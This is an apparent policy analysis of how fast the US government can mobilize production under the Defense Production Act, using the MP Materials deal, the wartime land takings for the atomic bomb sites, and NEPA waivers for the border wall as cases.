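Most Title III money comes from the DPA Fund, a Treasury account. At the end of each fiscal year, the fund may carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money, not counting money appropriated during that year. Any excess returns to the Treasury's general fund.

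### Two awards, from determination to output

MP Materials mines rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for missiles, drones and electric cars. In March 2025 President Trump invoked Title III for minerals in an executive order. In July the Department of Defense agreed to buy $400 million of the company's preferred stock. The company cited Section 303 as the legal basis in its securities filings, according to the Congressional Research Service, although the section does not mention buying shares. The purchase was eight times the $50 million limit, so it needed either an act of Congress or a waiver.

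The department also guaranteed the company $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, its main magnet material, for ten years. The market price in China was then about $63, according to Argus, which tracks commodity prices. The Payne Institute's *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* describes the guarantee as a "contract for difference", in which the government pays the gap between the market price and $110.

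The price protection began on October 1, 2025. MP Materials (2025) reported record output of 721 metric tons for the previous quarter. At that output and the July price, the gap of $47 per kilogram would cost the government about $34 million a quarter. The government would pay nothing if the market price rose above $110.

The department also promised to buy all the magnets from a new factory called 10X. Center on Global Energy Policy's *MP Materials Deal Marks a Significant Shift in US Rare Earths Policy* gives the factory's planned capacity as 10,000 metric tons a year, while the Payne Institute reaches that total only by including an existing plant. S&P Global's *MP Materials signs rare earth supply deal with major automaker* reports that in 2026 the company still expected 10X to start operating in 2028. The executive order and the negotiations took about four months, and the factory will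 take at least another two and a half years.

An energy award followed a similar timeline. One of Trump's April 2026 determinations named transformers, transmission lines and other grid equipment as essential to national defense. In mid-October the Department of Energy announced up to $50 million to increase transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia, in a project that should take two years. Even with the waiver, the announcement came six months after the determination.

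The department had made less progress under another April determination, which covered petroleum refining. On October 22 it announced up to $150 million for refineries but had not finished choosing the recipients, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

### A large request and a stopgap budget

The Department of Defense asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027. This is more than twice the $13.1 billion that Congress had appropriated for all DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, most of it for the pandemic. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

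The department may not be able to spend so much quickly. In Schadlow's 2025 snapshot, officials had committed only about 18 percent of $2 billion. If Congress put $30.4 billion into the fund under the ordinary rules, officials would have until the end of fiscal year 2028 to commit all but $750 million of it.

The stopgap law's ban on new production can delay a supplier as well as the missile. Suppose a new missile is due to receive its first production funding on October 1, 2026, and its rocket motor supplier needs 24 months to build a line. If Congress passes full-year funding on time, the line is ready in October 2028. If stopgap laws last until March 31, 2027, as the administration has suggested, the line is ready in April 2029. A priority rating can't recover those six months, because the supplier has no contract to rate during that time.

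Title III could recover some of them. Officials could use older balances in the DPA Fund, which the ban does not cover, to help the supplier start building before the missile's production funding arrives.

The Defense Plant Corporation could pay for a factory before Congress appropriated the money, because it borrowed from the Treasury and let the military repay it later. This was one of its main advantages. Title III cannot do the same, because Section 303 exempts purchases from many other laws but not from the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money before Congress has appropriated it.

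### What H.R. 7688 would change

The House bill to renew the DPA would rewrite many of the rules for Title III.

| Subject | Current law | H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the determination for purchases and subsidies | The President | A member of the Defense Production Act Committee, an interagency body |
| Notice to Congress for large awards | Above $50 million | Above $100 million |
| Act of Congress for large purchases and subsidies | Above $50 million | Not required |
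| Emergency waiver of these steps | Available | Removed |
| Uncommitted money the fund may carry over | $750 million | $2 billion, with waivers of up to a year |
| Fund manager | Secretary of Defense | Secretary of the Treasury |
| Government shareholding in a company | No specific rule | Less than 15 percent |
| Length of a subsidy | No limit | One year, with renewals of up to 180 days |

The bill would speed up the ordinary procedure by letting an official approve a $300 million missile motor plant without an act of Congress. It would slow down the emergency procedure, because even in an emergency the official would have to make the determination and notify the committees.

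Some of the bill's new limits could make long commitments harder. The government's stake in MP Materials was 15 percent when the deal was announced, so the bill would have barred it. A one-year limit on subsidies would also complicate a ten-year price guarantee if lawyers treated the payments as subsidies. For minerals, though, the bill separately authorizes price floors and purchase agreements, including with companies in NATO countries.

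In June 2026 Representative Warren Davidson proposed adding the bill to the annual defense authorization act (Davidson (2026), in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*), which could let it pass the Senate without a separate vote.

### Subsidies and the meaning of defense

The April determinations drew on $1 billion that Congress provided in July 2025 with almost no instructions on how to spend it. Besides the grid and refinery money, the Department of Energy had announced up to $425 million for 13 coal-fired power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal in California and $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York by late October 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) calls the act "a piggy bank of sorts" and notes that officials announced several awards alongside Republican candidates in close races.

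Critics from both parties have objected to such uses. Senator John McCain called the Obama administration's spending on biofuels for the Navy an "alarming departure" from how presidents had used the act. The Trump White House called Biden's use of the act for solar panels an abuse and rescinded those actions in March 2025.

There is little legal support for the objection that energy projects fall outside the Defense Production Act. Congress added energy to the act in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, critical infrastructure in 2003 and homeland security in 2009. A pipeline or a solar factory can plausibly fit within the act's definition of national defense.

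Defenders answer that a shortage of one civilian material can stop a weapons line. Jeb Nadaner, a former Trump administration official whom Schadlow quotes, values the act for filling gaps in supply chains that "can stop the production of crucial military systems". Military bases also depend on the civilian grid and fuel supply. The defenders' argument is good for rare earth magnets, which go directly into missiles and fighter jets, but weaker for a coal export terminal, whose product leaves the country. The administration argues, however, that exports strengthen allies' energy security.

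Neither side has much evidence about results. The Department of Defense gave companies $200 million for munitions projects in 2018 and 2019, but Schadlow could not connect that money to any change in current munitions production. She knows of no comprehensive study of the act's effect on the defense industry.

The wartime Corporation had one safeguard that the energy awards lack. Nearly every plant it financed had been requested by a sponsor, usually a military department, that wanted the output and often promised to repay much of the cost. This did not prevent waste. The Corporation's auditors found an "excessive disregard of cost" and blamed much of it on sponsors with little of their own money at stake.

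## Taking land for plants: Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos

Willow Run was built on Henry Ford's own land, but the atomic bomb program needed three very large sites that were partly in use by farmers, ranchers and a boarding school. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a court order gave the Army possession of 56,200 acres eight days after the War Department approved the purchase. The order for Hanford, Washington, came 15 days after approval. The first reactor at Oak Ridge started up 13 months after the court order, and the first at Hanford 19 months after. More than a year after the war ended, the government was still arguing with Hanford's former owners about money.

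### From petition to price

Condemnation is a lawsuit. In its ordinary form, the government files a petition, a court fixes the price, and the government gets the land when it pays. The Declaration of Taking Act of 1931 lets the government have the land before anyone has agreed on the price:

1. The government files a petition in a federal court for the land it wants.
2. It files a declaration of taking. Under the current version of the law, section 3114 of Title 40 of the US Code, this document must give the legal authority and the public use, describe and map the land, specify the interest the government is acquiring and estimate fair compensation.
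3. It deposits the estimated amount with the court, and title passes at once.
4. The court decides when the occupants must leave and can release part of the deposit to the owner.
5. The two sides settle, or a trial fixes the price. The government pays any shortfall, with interest.

The Army deposited $8,572 for one Oak Ridge farm. Owners there could usually withdraw 75 percent of a deposit, or about $6,400 for this farm, while they waited for the rest. A "jury of view", a five-person panel that inspects the land under Tennessee law, valued the farm at $12,250. Either side could appeal to an ordinary jury, which awarded $16,000 in this case. The government then owed another $7,428 plus interest.

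A declaration of taking takes time to prepare, because someone has to find each owner and map and appraise each tract. Title II of the Second War Powers Act of March 1942, which also widened the power to allocate materials, removed this wait. The government could now occupy land and build on it as soon as it filed its petition. If it bought land instead, it could start building before the Attorney General approved the title.

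The government could take possession of land years before it took title. In *United States v. Dow*, it entered a strip of land within ten days of a court order and finished a pipeline across it in 1943, but did not file a declaration of taking until May 1946.

### Three sites, three timetables

The official history by the Manhattan District, which built the bomb, covers the Oak Ridge purchase in one volume (1947) and Hanford in another. Both volumes defend the Army's conduct, so their dates are more reliable than their judgments of that conduct. Most of the Los Alamos dates come from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973).

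| | Oak Ridge | Hanford | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site report or survey | September 26, 1942 | January 2, 1943 | November 1942 |
| War Department approval | September 29, 1942 | February 8, 1943 | November 1942 |
| Right to enter | October 7, 1942 (court order) | February 23, 1943 (court order) | November 1942 (school's permission) |
| First occupants out | Mid-November 1942 | April 28, 1943 | February 8, 1943 (school closed) |
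| First declaration of taking | November 18, 1942 | May 20, 1943 | May 1943 or later (the first petition was in May) |
| Main construction begins | February 1943 (X-10 reactor) | August 1943 (B Reactor) | Winter of 1942 to 1943 |
| First operation | November 4, 1943 | September 26, 1944 | Spring 1943 |
| Area controlled | 58,800 acres | 428,000 acres | 49,400 acres |
| People displaced | Owners of 806 tracts; the Army's history does not count residents | About 1,500 residents | A school and about two dozen homesteaders |

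At Oak Ridge, the court order let owners stay wherever they did not interfere with the project. The Army cleared the areas it needed first and gave most other owners deadlines between December and February. The first owners had less than six weeks from the order to leave. Their deadline came a few days before the government filed the first declarations of taking, so they had to move out before it had deposited any money for them.

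The Army normally preferred to buy land by agreement, but it condemned nearly all of Oak Ridge because many titles had defects that would have delayed an ordinary sale. With condemnation, it could deposit the money and let the court decide who should receive it.

The owners had trouble finding anywhere to go. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and flood control agency, had recently taken much of the best bottomland nearby for its reservoirs, and some families had already moved once to make way for them. Land prices jumped for miles around as the new buyers arrived. Trucks were scarce, the government was rationing tires and gasoline, and construction workers were moving into houses that the families might have rented.

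At Hanford the Army took outright only the land it needed most, about 127,000 acres. It leased another 189,000 acres, mostly poor grazing land, for an average of 10.6 cents an acre per year. On another 41,000 acres, it usually paid owners $1 per tract to promise that they would do nothing to increase the population. The government already owned the remaining 71,000 acres.

The Army did not need all of Hanford when it got the possession order in February, so it let most farmers stay and plant. It wanted to save food and avoid moving large numbers of people at once, but the decision made the dispute worse. The first appraisals valued the land as of February 23, when the crops were dormant. Crops then did exceptionally well that year, and prices kept rising. The Department of Justice decided that values should date from the declaration of taking or the physical takeover, whichever came earlier,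 so appraisers had to revise their figures for every tract not yet bought.

By summer the Army owned some farms while neighboring ones were still privately owned, and people were stealing fruit from both. On July 5, the Army ordered all the remaining owners to leave the core area on two days' notice. It then hired Prison Industries, a federal organization that employed convicts, to bring in the harvest. The National Park Service's *About Hanford* says owners got 30 to 90 days' notice. That may be true of other owners, but not of those who had stayed for the harvest.

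The Army also barred the Wanapum, the Nez Perce and the tribes of the Yakama and Umatilla reservations from land they had long used for traditional practices, a loss that trials over the market price of orchards could not remedy.

### Los Alamos: land the government already owned

The Army needed an isolated site for the laboratory that would design the atomic bomb. It preferred the Los Alamos Ranch School, in New Mexico, to a site at Jemez Springs partly because the federal government already owned most of the surrounding land. The school also had 54 buildings, enough to house the first arrivals. At Jemez Springs, the Army would have had to build 70 percent of the housing it needed immediately.

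A. J. Connell, the director of the Los Alamos Ranch School, let the Army onto the property in November 1942. Secretary of War Henry Stimson announced in a letter on December 7 that the Army was taking over the school, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Civilian Displacement* (2017). The last class hurried through its courses while crews dug trenches outside. The school closed on February 8, 1943, according to *Ranch School closes, "Buck Rogers Project" begins*.

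The paperwork for most of the site came after the digging had started. On March 22, Stimson asked the Secretary of Agriculture for the use of about 45,000 acres of Forest Service land, more than 90 percent of the site, and he had permission by April 8. Ranchers who held grazing permits there received $20 to $30 for each animal. The Army filed its petitions to condemn private land between May and December. According to the laboratory's history, the slow transfer of titles did not hold up the project because the Army already had the right to use the land.

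The small private holdings produced the longest dispute. Most belonged to Hispano homesteaders, who typically farmed the plateau in summer and wintered in the valley. The laboratory's history reports a few objections to the prices but no special problems. Descendants remember armed soldiers, letters in English that nobody translated, and wagons and tools that the families could not retrieve.

The homesteaders at Los Alamos received $7 to $23 an acre, while the owners of the nearby Anchor Ranch, who had hired lawyers, got $43 an acre for land alone, according to the National Park Service's *Hispanic Homesteaders and the Los Alamos National Laboratory*. Better soil or access could account for part of that gap. The $350,000 that the school received is a poor comparison because the Army mainly wanted its buildings.

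About 200 former residents and descendants sued the Department of Energy in 2000. They argued that the Army had illegally evicted 34 families, and they sought 2,500 acres of undeveloped land, according to High Country News' *Homesteaders sue over ancestral land*. In 2004 Congress set up a $10 million fund to settle the claims, 24 times what the Army had paid for the entire site, not adjusted for inflation. The government denied taking the land illegally but acknowledged that it had paid the homesteaders less than it paid other owners and that many of them had no lawyer.

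### Were the first offers too low?

At Oak Ridge, local newspapers published the amount of each deposit, so owners could see what their neighbors had been offered. Owners began to organize, and by May 1943 the first case had reached a jury, which awarded $22,000 for a farm the Army had appraised at $15,000.

| Outcome for Oak Ridge land bought outright | Tracts | First appraisal | Final amount, with interest | Change |
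|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner accepted the appraisal or less | 506 | $938,000 | $934,000 | −0.4% |
| Owner negotiated a higher price | 151 | $481,000 | $641,000 | +33% |
| Jury set the price | 149 | $717,000 | $1,011,000 | +41% |
| All tracts | 806 | $2,136,000 | $2,585,000 | +21% |

Many owners told a House subcommittee in August 1943 that the appraisals were half what their farms were worth. The Army answered that if that were true, the land would have ended up costing about $77 an acre, but it actually cost $47. The Army also had an agricultural economist from another department check the appraisals, and the economist found them generous enough.

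The Army's average is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes the 506 tracts whose owners took the first offer, and some of them may have accepted because they needed the money to move. The appraisers relied on past sales, which showed fairly well what a farm would have fetched before the project but were a poor guide to what a similar farm cost once hundreds of displaced families were looking for one. The law required the government to pay the market value of the land, but not the cost of moving. An appraisal could therefore roughly meet the legal standard and still leave a family unable to replace its farm.

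The evidence from Hanford is also mixed. Two local real estate agents checked 140 of the Army's appraisals and arrived at a slightly lower total. Yet the juries that sat from October 1943 awarded far more than the Army had offered, in some cases more than the owners' witnesses had asked for. The jurors came from communities where many people believed a rumor that the Army was taking the farms for the profit of DuPont, the chemical company building the plant. The Army could not explain the project because it was secret.

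Higher awards made other owners less willing to settle. Before the first trial, the Army settled about 108 tracts a month. Over the next six months, it averaged fewer than seven a month. The pace recovered to about 75 a month after April 1944, when officials agreed to pay up to 20 percent more than the highest appraisal for farmland.

In October 1944 Norman Littell, who headed the Justice Department's land cases, told the court that the War Department's appraisals contained basic errors. He asked the judge to schedule no more trials until his staff had reviewed the remaining tracts. Littell lost his job the next month. At the end of 1946, 237 Hanford cases were still open.

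Owners who refused to sell also waited longer for any money. The judge required a completely clear title before releasing part of a deposit. *Hanford Engineer Works, Washington*, a War Department status memo, reported that officials had paid the owners of all 683 tracts bought by agreement but had made partial payments on only 226 of about 1,200 condemned tracts.

The higher awards hardly affected the cost of the bomb. The Hanford land cost about $5.1 million, less than the $5.7 million the Army had allowed for it. Land at all three sites cost about $8.1 million, out of about $2 billion for the whole project. The Army could have doubled every offer for less than half of 1 percent of that budget. Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran Hanford, tried to settle out of court because time mattered more to the project than money, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Higher initial offers would probably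 have served that aim better, but the rules limited his negotiators to the appraised value.

### How much time the law saved

How much time these powers saved depends on what the Army would have done without them. If it had had to agree on a price with every owner before building, construction at Hanford would not have started until 1947 at the earliest. Compared with that, taking the land first and settling the price later saved years.

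But the 1931 act already allowed this. The Second War Powers Act saved only the time between possession and the first declarations of taking, about six weeks at Oak Ridge and twelve at Hanford. Construction of both reactors began months after those declarations. If the lawyers had filed first for the reactor sites, the government might have obtained them in time under the 1931 act.

By mid-February 1943, builders were already at work on X-10, but the government had title to less than half of Oak Ridge. Without the possession order, it might have had to delay roads, housing or the security perimeter. The order was less useful at Hanford, where the Army admitted that the project was not yet ready to use all the land.

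Construction took far longer than any of these steps, at about nine months for X-10 and about thirteen for B Reactor. At Hanford, the 15 days between approval and possession were less than 3 percent of the time from approval to the reactor's start. Court delays could have held up the project, but speeding up the proceedings could have saved two weeks at most.

### Taking land now

The land power in the Second War Powers Act ended on December 28, 1945, according to *Title 50, Appendix* of the U.S. Code (2002). The declaration of taking remains in section 3114 and does not require a war or an emergency. An owner cannot stop the transfer of title by appealing.

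A separate law, section 2663 of Title 10, lets the military departments condemn land for munitions plants and certain other defense works. In wartime, or when war is imminent, they may take and use the land as soon as they file the petition, much as the Army did in 1942. In peacetime they normally need a declaration of taking and a court order setting when the occupants must leave.

The transfer can still happen in a day, so the speed of a taking depends mainly on preparation. At Oak Ridge, the first declarations came seven weeks after the land office opened, with a staff of 54, some working double shifts. A single plant on a few tracts would involve much less work. But Congress has to authorize the purchase and fund the deposit, and a stopgap budget could delay both.

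People living on land the government takes now have more protection than the farmers of 1942 did. The House subcommittee had recommended that prices reflect the cost of moving to a comparable property, and the Army replied that this would take an act of Congress. In 1970 Congress passed the Uniform Relocation Act, which provides payments for moving and directs agencies to give residents at least 90 days' written notice where practicable. Once the money and authority are in place, the government would therefore probably need a few weeks to take empty land in peacetime, and three months or more to take land where people live.

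Federal land is often quicker to obtain because there is no private owner to pay and no title to clear. If the plant goes on an existing military base, the department may not need to acquire anything. If another agency controls the land, the two can arrange a transfer or a permit, as the Army and the Forest Service did in 17 days. People with grazing permits, mineral leases or treaty rights may still have claims, and the project may need an environmental review. The site also needs water and electricity. The Army recommended Hanford only after confirming that enough power was available there. If a federal site has no power line, building one could easily take longer than the time saved on acquiring the land.

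## Waiving environmental review and permits

When the Army built reactors at Oak Ridge and Hanford, no general federal law required it to study how they would affect the rivers or the people downstream. On January 1, 1970, President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major project before they approve, fund or build it. Among studies finished in 2024, the most thorough type took a median of 26 months, about twice as long as it took to build Hanford's first reactor.

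The government has several ways to shorten or avoid this review. The strongest is a power Congress created for barriers along the Mexican border, which lets one official waive any law that would slow construction. The government has had this power since 2005 and has used it dozens of times, yet hundreds of miles of the planned wall remain unbuilt. The wall is therefore good evidence of which delays remain after the government waives the law.

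### What the act requires

NEPA requires an agency to study a project's harms and consider alternatives, but the agency may still approve the project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), the act covers "major federal actions", which include the government's own construction and its permits and funding for private projects. It excludes projects with little or no federal money or control. A missile company that expands its plant with its own money may therefore need no review unless it needs a federal permit. If the government pays for the same expansion under Title III, NEPA could apply.

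| Level of review | When an agency uses it | Usual limits | Share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a listed type that normally has no significant effect | Usually no study | 95% or more |
| Environmental assessment | Significant effects are unlikely, or nobody knows yet | 1 year, 75 pages | About 4% |
| Environmental impact statement | Significant effects are reasonably foreseeable | 2 years, 150 to 300 pages | 1% or less |

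Congress added the deadlines for environmental reviews in 2023, and only a project's sponsor can sue to enforce them. Signal Peak Energy, a coal company, sued in February 2024. The judge ruled in August that the suit was premature because the agency might still finish on time or extend the deadline. The agency issued the environmental impact statement in June 2025.

The best official figures come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, measured the time from an agency's public notice that it would prepare a statement to publication of the final statement. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024, when 41 percent took two years or less. Agencies then typically took almost three more months to issue a decision.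 Environmental assessments are much quicker. Those the Department of Transportation began and completed between 2021 and 2023 averaged 9.6 months.

A few very slow reviews raise the average well above the median. For 2021 to 2024, the median time from first notice to decision was 2.5 years and the average was 3.8. From 2010 to 2024, agencies finished 118 environmental impact statements within a year, while 15 took between 13 and 14 years. A sponsor deciding whether to invest has to consider the slow cases too, because it can't know in advance how long its own review will take.

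### Six ways to shorten or avoid a review

The table lists the main routes from weakest to strongest.

| Route | Who decides | What the decision-maker must show | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The agency | The project fits a listed type and nothing unusual applies | Whether the agency created and used the category reasonably |
| Emergency arrangements | The agency, traditionally with the Council on Environmental Quality | The action can't wait for a normal review | Whether an emergency existed, and whether to stop the work |
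| Shortened agency procedure | The agency | The project qualifies for the fast track | The finished review, as usual |
| National-security exemption from another environmental law | The President or the Secretary of Defense | National security or the country's paramount interest requires it | Varies by law |
| Act of Congress for one project | Congress | Nothing | Whatever the act leaves open, and constitutional claims |
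| Full waiver | An official named by Congress | The official considers the waiver necessary | Under the border law, only constitutional claims |

An agency can meet environmental review requirements in days if a suitable categorical exclusion exists. Since 2023, it has also been able to use another agency's exclusion after consulting that agency. To create a new exclusion, an agency needs evidence. A federal appeals court threw out an exclusion for Forest Service projects that cleared up to 1,000 acres of flammable growth, partly because the service had collected data only to justify a decision it had already made.

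Emergency arrangements let an agency act first and complete some of the environmental review later. The Navy sought them after a judge restricted its sonar training off southern California, which environmental groups said harmed whales. The Council on Environmental Quality approved the arrangements, but the lower courts did not accept that there was an emergency. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions without deciding whether there was one. It held that the public interest in realistic training outweighed the harm to the animals.

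The decision also made it harder to stop other projects. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that irreparable harm is likely, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction serves the public interest. Defenders of a missile plant would have a strong argument on the last two points, but a weaker one in peacetime if the plant were years from producing anything.

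The shortened procedures are mostly recent. President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, and the Department of the Interior then adopted procedures meant to review certain energy and mineral projects in weeks. Those procedures could speed up a mine that supplies a weapons plant, but not the plant itself. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to find or create categorical exclusions for large data centers. None of these measures repealed NEPA, so opponents can still argue in court that a review done in weeks missed something important.

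The council also withdrew its government-wide NEPA regulations, the first of which dated from 1978. The withdrawal took effect on April 11, 2025, and the council published a follow-up rule in the Federal Register on January 8, 2026. Each agency now relies on the statute and its own procedures. Agencies have more freedom to write faster procedures, but a project that needs approval from several agencies may face several sets of rules. Courts can also review the new procedures.

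The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned a railroad that would carry oil out of Utah, may have done more to reduce the risk of long delays. The Court told judges to defer to an agency's choices about which effects to study and in how much detail. A flaw in the review may also not be enough to cancel a project's approval unless there is reason to think the agency might have refused it after a better review. An agency that expects this deference has less reason to spend an extra year protecting its environmental impact statement against lawsuits.

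NEPA has no general exemption for national security, though an agency can keep classified parts of a review secret. Some other environmental laws do. Under the Endangered Species Act, a cabinet-level committee must exempt a project if the Secretary of Defense finds the exemption necessary for national security. The President can exempt federal facilities from some air pollution rules. Each exemption applies to only one law, so a plant might need several and still need a NEPA review.

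Congress can do more by passing a law. In 2023 it approved the remaining federal permits for the Mountain Valley Pipeline, a gas line through West Virginia and Virginia that lawsuits had repeatedly stopped, and barred courts from reviewing them. The pipeline began operating the next year. Congress can also override NEPA by setting an agency a deadline too short for an environmental review, because courts have held that NEPA does not apply when it clearly conflicts with another statute.

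### The power to waive every law

Congress first granted a waiver for border barriers in the immigration law of 1996, which ordered fencing along 14 miles near San Diego. The Attorney General could waive NEPA and the Endangered Species Act to get it built quickly. In 2005 Congress extended the power to "all legal requirements" and gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Barriers Along the U.S. Border* (2023) explains. The Secretary has "sole discretion" to decide which waivers are necessary, and a waiver takes effect when the department publishes it in the Federal Register.

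An early House version, analyzed by the Congressional Research Service (2008), would have barred courts from reviewing waivers. The final law allows a lawsuit only if it claims a violation of the Constitution. The losing side can appeal only by asking the Supreme Court to hear the case. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. McAleenan*, U.S. District Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson, now a Supreme Court justice, ruled that federal courts could not hear non-constitutional challenges to waivers. By October 2023, secretaries had used the power more than 30 times, and every constitutional challenge had failed.

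Officials who oppose the border wall have also used the waiver power. In October 2023, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas waived requirements under 26 laws for about 20 miles of barriers in Texas while saying that a border wall was "not the answer". Congress had provided the money for fiscal year 2019 and required the government to spend it on fencing. The department signed the construction contract two days before the money expired. A change of administration had delayed the work far more than any environmental law.

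PolitiFact counted three waivers in President Trump's second term by June 2025 and dozens more over the following year. The most disputed waivers cover the Big Bend region of Texas, which includes a national park and many family ranches.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 17 | The department waives environmental and other laws for the Big Bend sector |
| April 16 | A church preservation group, an environmental group and a resident sue |
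| May 15 | The department publishes another waiver |
| July 2 | The department adds more laws to the February waiver |
| August | Crews clear land in the national park, then stop after protests |
| October 2 | A federal judge halts construction and suspends the waivers |
| November 9 | The Supreme Court lets construction resume |

The law applies to areas of "high illegal entry". To meet this condition, the Department of Homeland Security cited more than 89,000 apprehensions in the sector over five fiscal years. Opponents pointed to more recent numbers. According to ABC News' *How Texas landowners are fighting back against Trump's border wall* (2026), the Border Patrol made 161 arrests in Big Bend in August 2026, out of 8,870 along the southern border. The sector covers about a quarter of that border.

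Plaintiffs filed one suit in April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS waives statutory requirements to expedite border wall projects in Big Bend* (2026). They argued that the Secretary had gone beyond what Congress authorized, relying partly on the major questions doctrine, which a firm might also use against an unusual order under the DPA. In another case, Cook's *Federal judge extends pause on Big Bend border security construction* (2026) reports that in late August a judge in San Antonio extended a pause on new ground-disturbing work. The October order was much broader, stopping all construction in the Big Bend project, including in the national park and a state park, according to Cantrell's *Judge halts Big Bend area border wall construction, use of federal waivers* (2026).

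The Supreme Court suspended the order after 38 days, in an unsigned 8-1 opinion (García, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Big Bend border wall project to resume*). The majority found the government "exceedingly likely to prevail" in arguing that the lower court had no jurisdiction (Silverman, 2026, *Ketanji Brown Jackson breaks with SCOTUS on Big Bend border wall build*). Justice Jackson dissented without explaining her vote.

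The limits on lawsuits therefore held, although the government lost more than five weeks in this region. A waiver without those limits would have been much more vulnerable to legal challenge, because the case could have gone through the ordinary appeals courts first.

### What still delayed the wall

| Period | What the government built | Average miles per week |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 to January 2021 | 458 miles of barrier panels, 81% of them replacing older barriers | 2.2 |
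| January 2025 to January 2026 | 30 miles of barriers of all kinds | 0.6 |
| Most of 2026 until June | Primary wall | 2.6 |
| Mid-June to early November 2026 | About 79 miles of primary wall | 3.9 |

The first row comes from *Southwest Border* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The later figures come from the department's data. Gibson (2026), in *Trump's biggest project is running out of time*, reports that about 619 miles of primary wall remained to be built on November 10 and calculates that the current pace would finish it in late 2029. Customs and Border Protection, the agency building the wall, puts its pace at about 12 miles a week, which probably includes secondary walls and barriers in the river.

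Land ownership explains much of why some stretches were easier to build than others. From 2017 to 2021, the government built mostly on federal land, so it could start without first buying property, which officials told GAO could take years. Only about 30 percent of the border is federal land, and most of the remaining wall has to cross private or state land in Texas. GAO's *Southwest Border* (2020) found that the Border Patrol planned on 21 to 30 months to acquire private land in south Texas, compared with 12 months elsewhere. Old land records were incomplete, and owners needed access to any property left between the wall and the river.

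These figures give a rough idea of how much time the waiver saves. Suppose an impact statement would take 26 months, and design and contracting take 6 months and can happen during the review. On federal land, the waiver cuts the wait from 26 months to 6. In south Texas, if the government can acquire land during the review, the waiver saves at most 5 months, and it saves nothing if acquiring the land takes 26 months or longer.

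The government can condemn land when owners refuse to sell, but it first has to find them, survey the property and usually negotiate. By October 2026, Customs and Border Protection had referred about 70 cases to the Justice Department during Trump's second term, and the department had resolved 50 of them without a trial. This suggests the slow part comes before the lawsuit, though the remaining cases may be the hardest.

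Contracting also caused delays. Congress appropriated $46.5 billion for the wall in July 2025, and the department announced the first contracts three months later. In late January 2026, contracts for about 200 miles were awaiting final approval, according to a memo obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Secretary Kristi Noem required her own sign-off on any contract over $100,000. A spokesperson denied that any border wall contracts were waiting for the Secretary, while a senior official said they were still in earlier reviews at headquarters. Either way, the department's own procedures caused the delay, and the Secretary could have changed them without a waiver.

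The waiver law provides no money. According to GAO, more than 70 percent of the money the Army Corps of Engineers committed to wall construction contracts from 2018 to 2020 came from military funds made available after President Trump declared a national emergency. President Biden's administration stopped using those funds for the wall and canceled the contracts that depended on them. The 2025 appropriation should be more secure. It remains available until September 30, 2029 (Greene 2026, *What's the Status of Trump's Border Wall?*), but at the current pace the last miles would be finished after that date.

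By June 2026 the agency had also dropped plans for hundreds of miles of physical wall in and near the Big Bend parks after local protests, according to Axios' *The clock is ticking on Trump's border wall* (2026).

It is unclear how much the waivers sped up construction of the wall. Nobody has published a comparison with similar stretches built under the ordinary rules, and there may be too few of those to make one. But waiving the law did not produce fast construction by itself. Only 30 miles were completed in the first year, even though the government had nearly unlimited authority to ignore environmental rules.

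### What H.R. 7688 would allow

The House bill to renew the DPA contains a smaller waiver power, which would let the government "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up both purchases of critical technologies and critical minerals and permitting for the infrastructure needed to produce or refine them. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define "relevant" or identify which permit requirements the government could waive.

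The border law covers "all legal requirements", while this provision mentions only regulations. An official could perhaps use the provision to shorten a comment period that an agency set by regulation, but probably could not use it to waive a statutory requirement, such as NEPA's impact statement. Many cases fall between these two, and lawyers would have to settle them. For a missile maker, the reference to critical technologies may matter more than the reference to minerals, if the definition covers the missile's parts.

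It is also unclear who would hold the power. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the President's. The June 2026 text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) places it next to the requirement that the agency heads who run the priority system write its rules. If the agency heads hold the power, a waiver could come faster, but agencies might interpret the power differently.

Congress is also considering H.R. 5929, which would put minerals projects that could receive Title III money on the federal permitting dashboard unless the project's sponsor declined. The dashboard belongs to a 2015 program for large projects, under which opponents have at most two years to sue over a federal authorization, instead of the usual six. Listing a project would shorten the time investors have to worry about a lawsuit, but not the review itself.

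### State and local permits

A factory that passes its federal review can still need state and local permits before it opens. States issue many of the air and water permits that federal pollution laws require, and cities and counties control zoning and building permits. A categorical exclusion under NEPA does not change any of these requirements, and the order on data centers does not stop a town from refusing to rezone a site.

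Congress can override state and local law if it says so clearly. The border waivers usually cover state laws on the same subjects as the federal laws they list. Even so, Texas has some influence over the wall because it owns land along 31 miles of the border. In July 2026 its General Land Office sent a cease-and-desist letter over construction it had not authorized.

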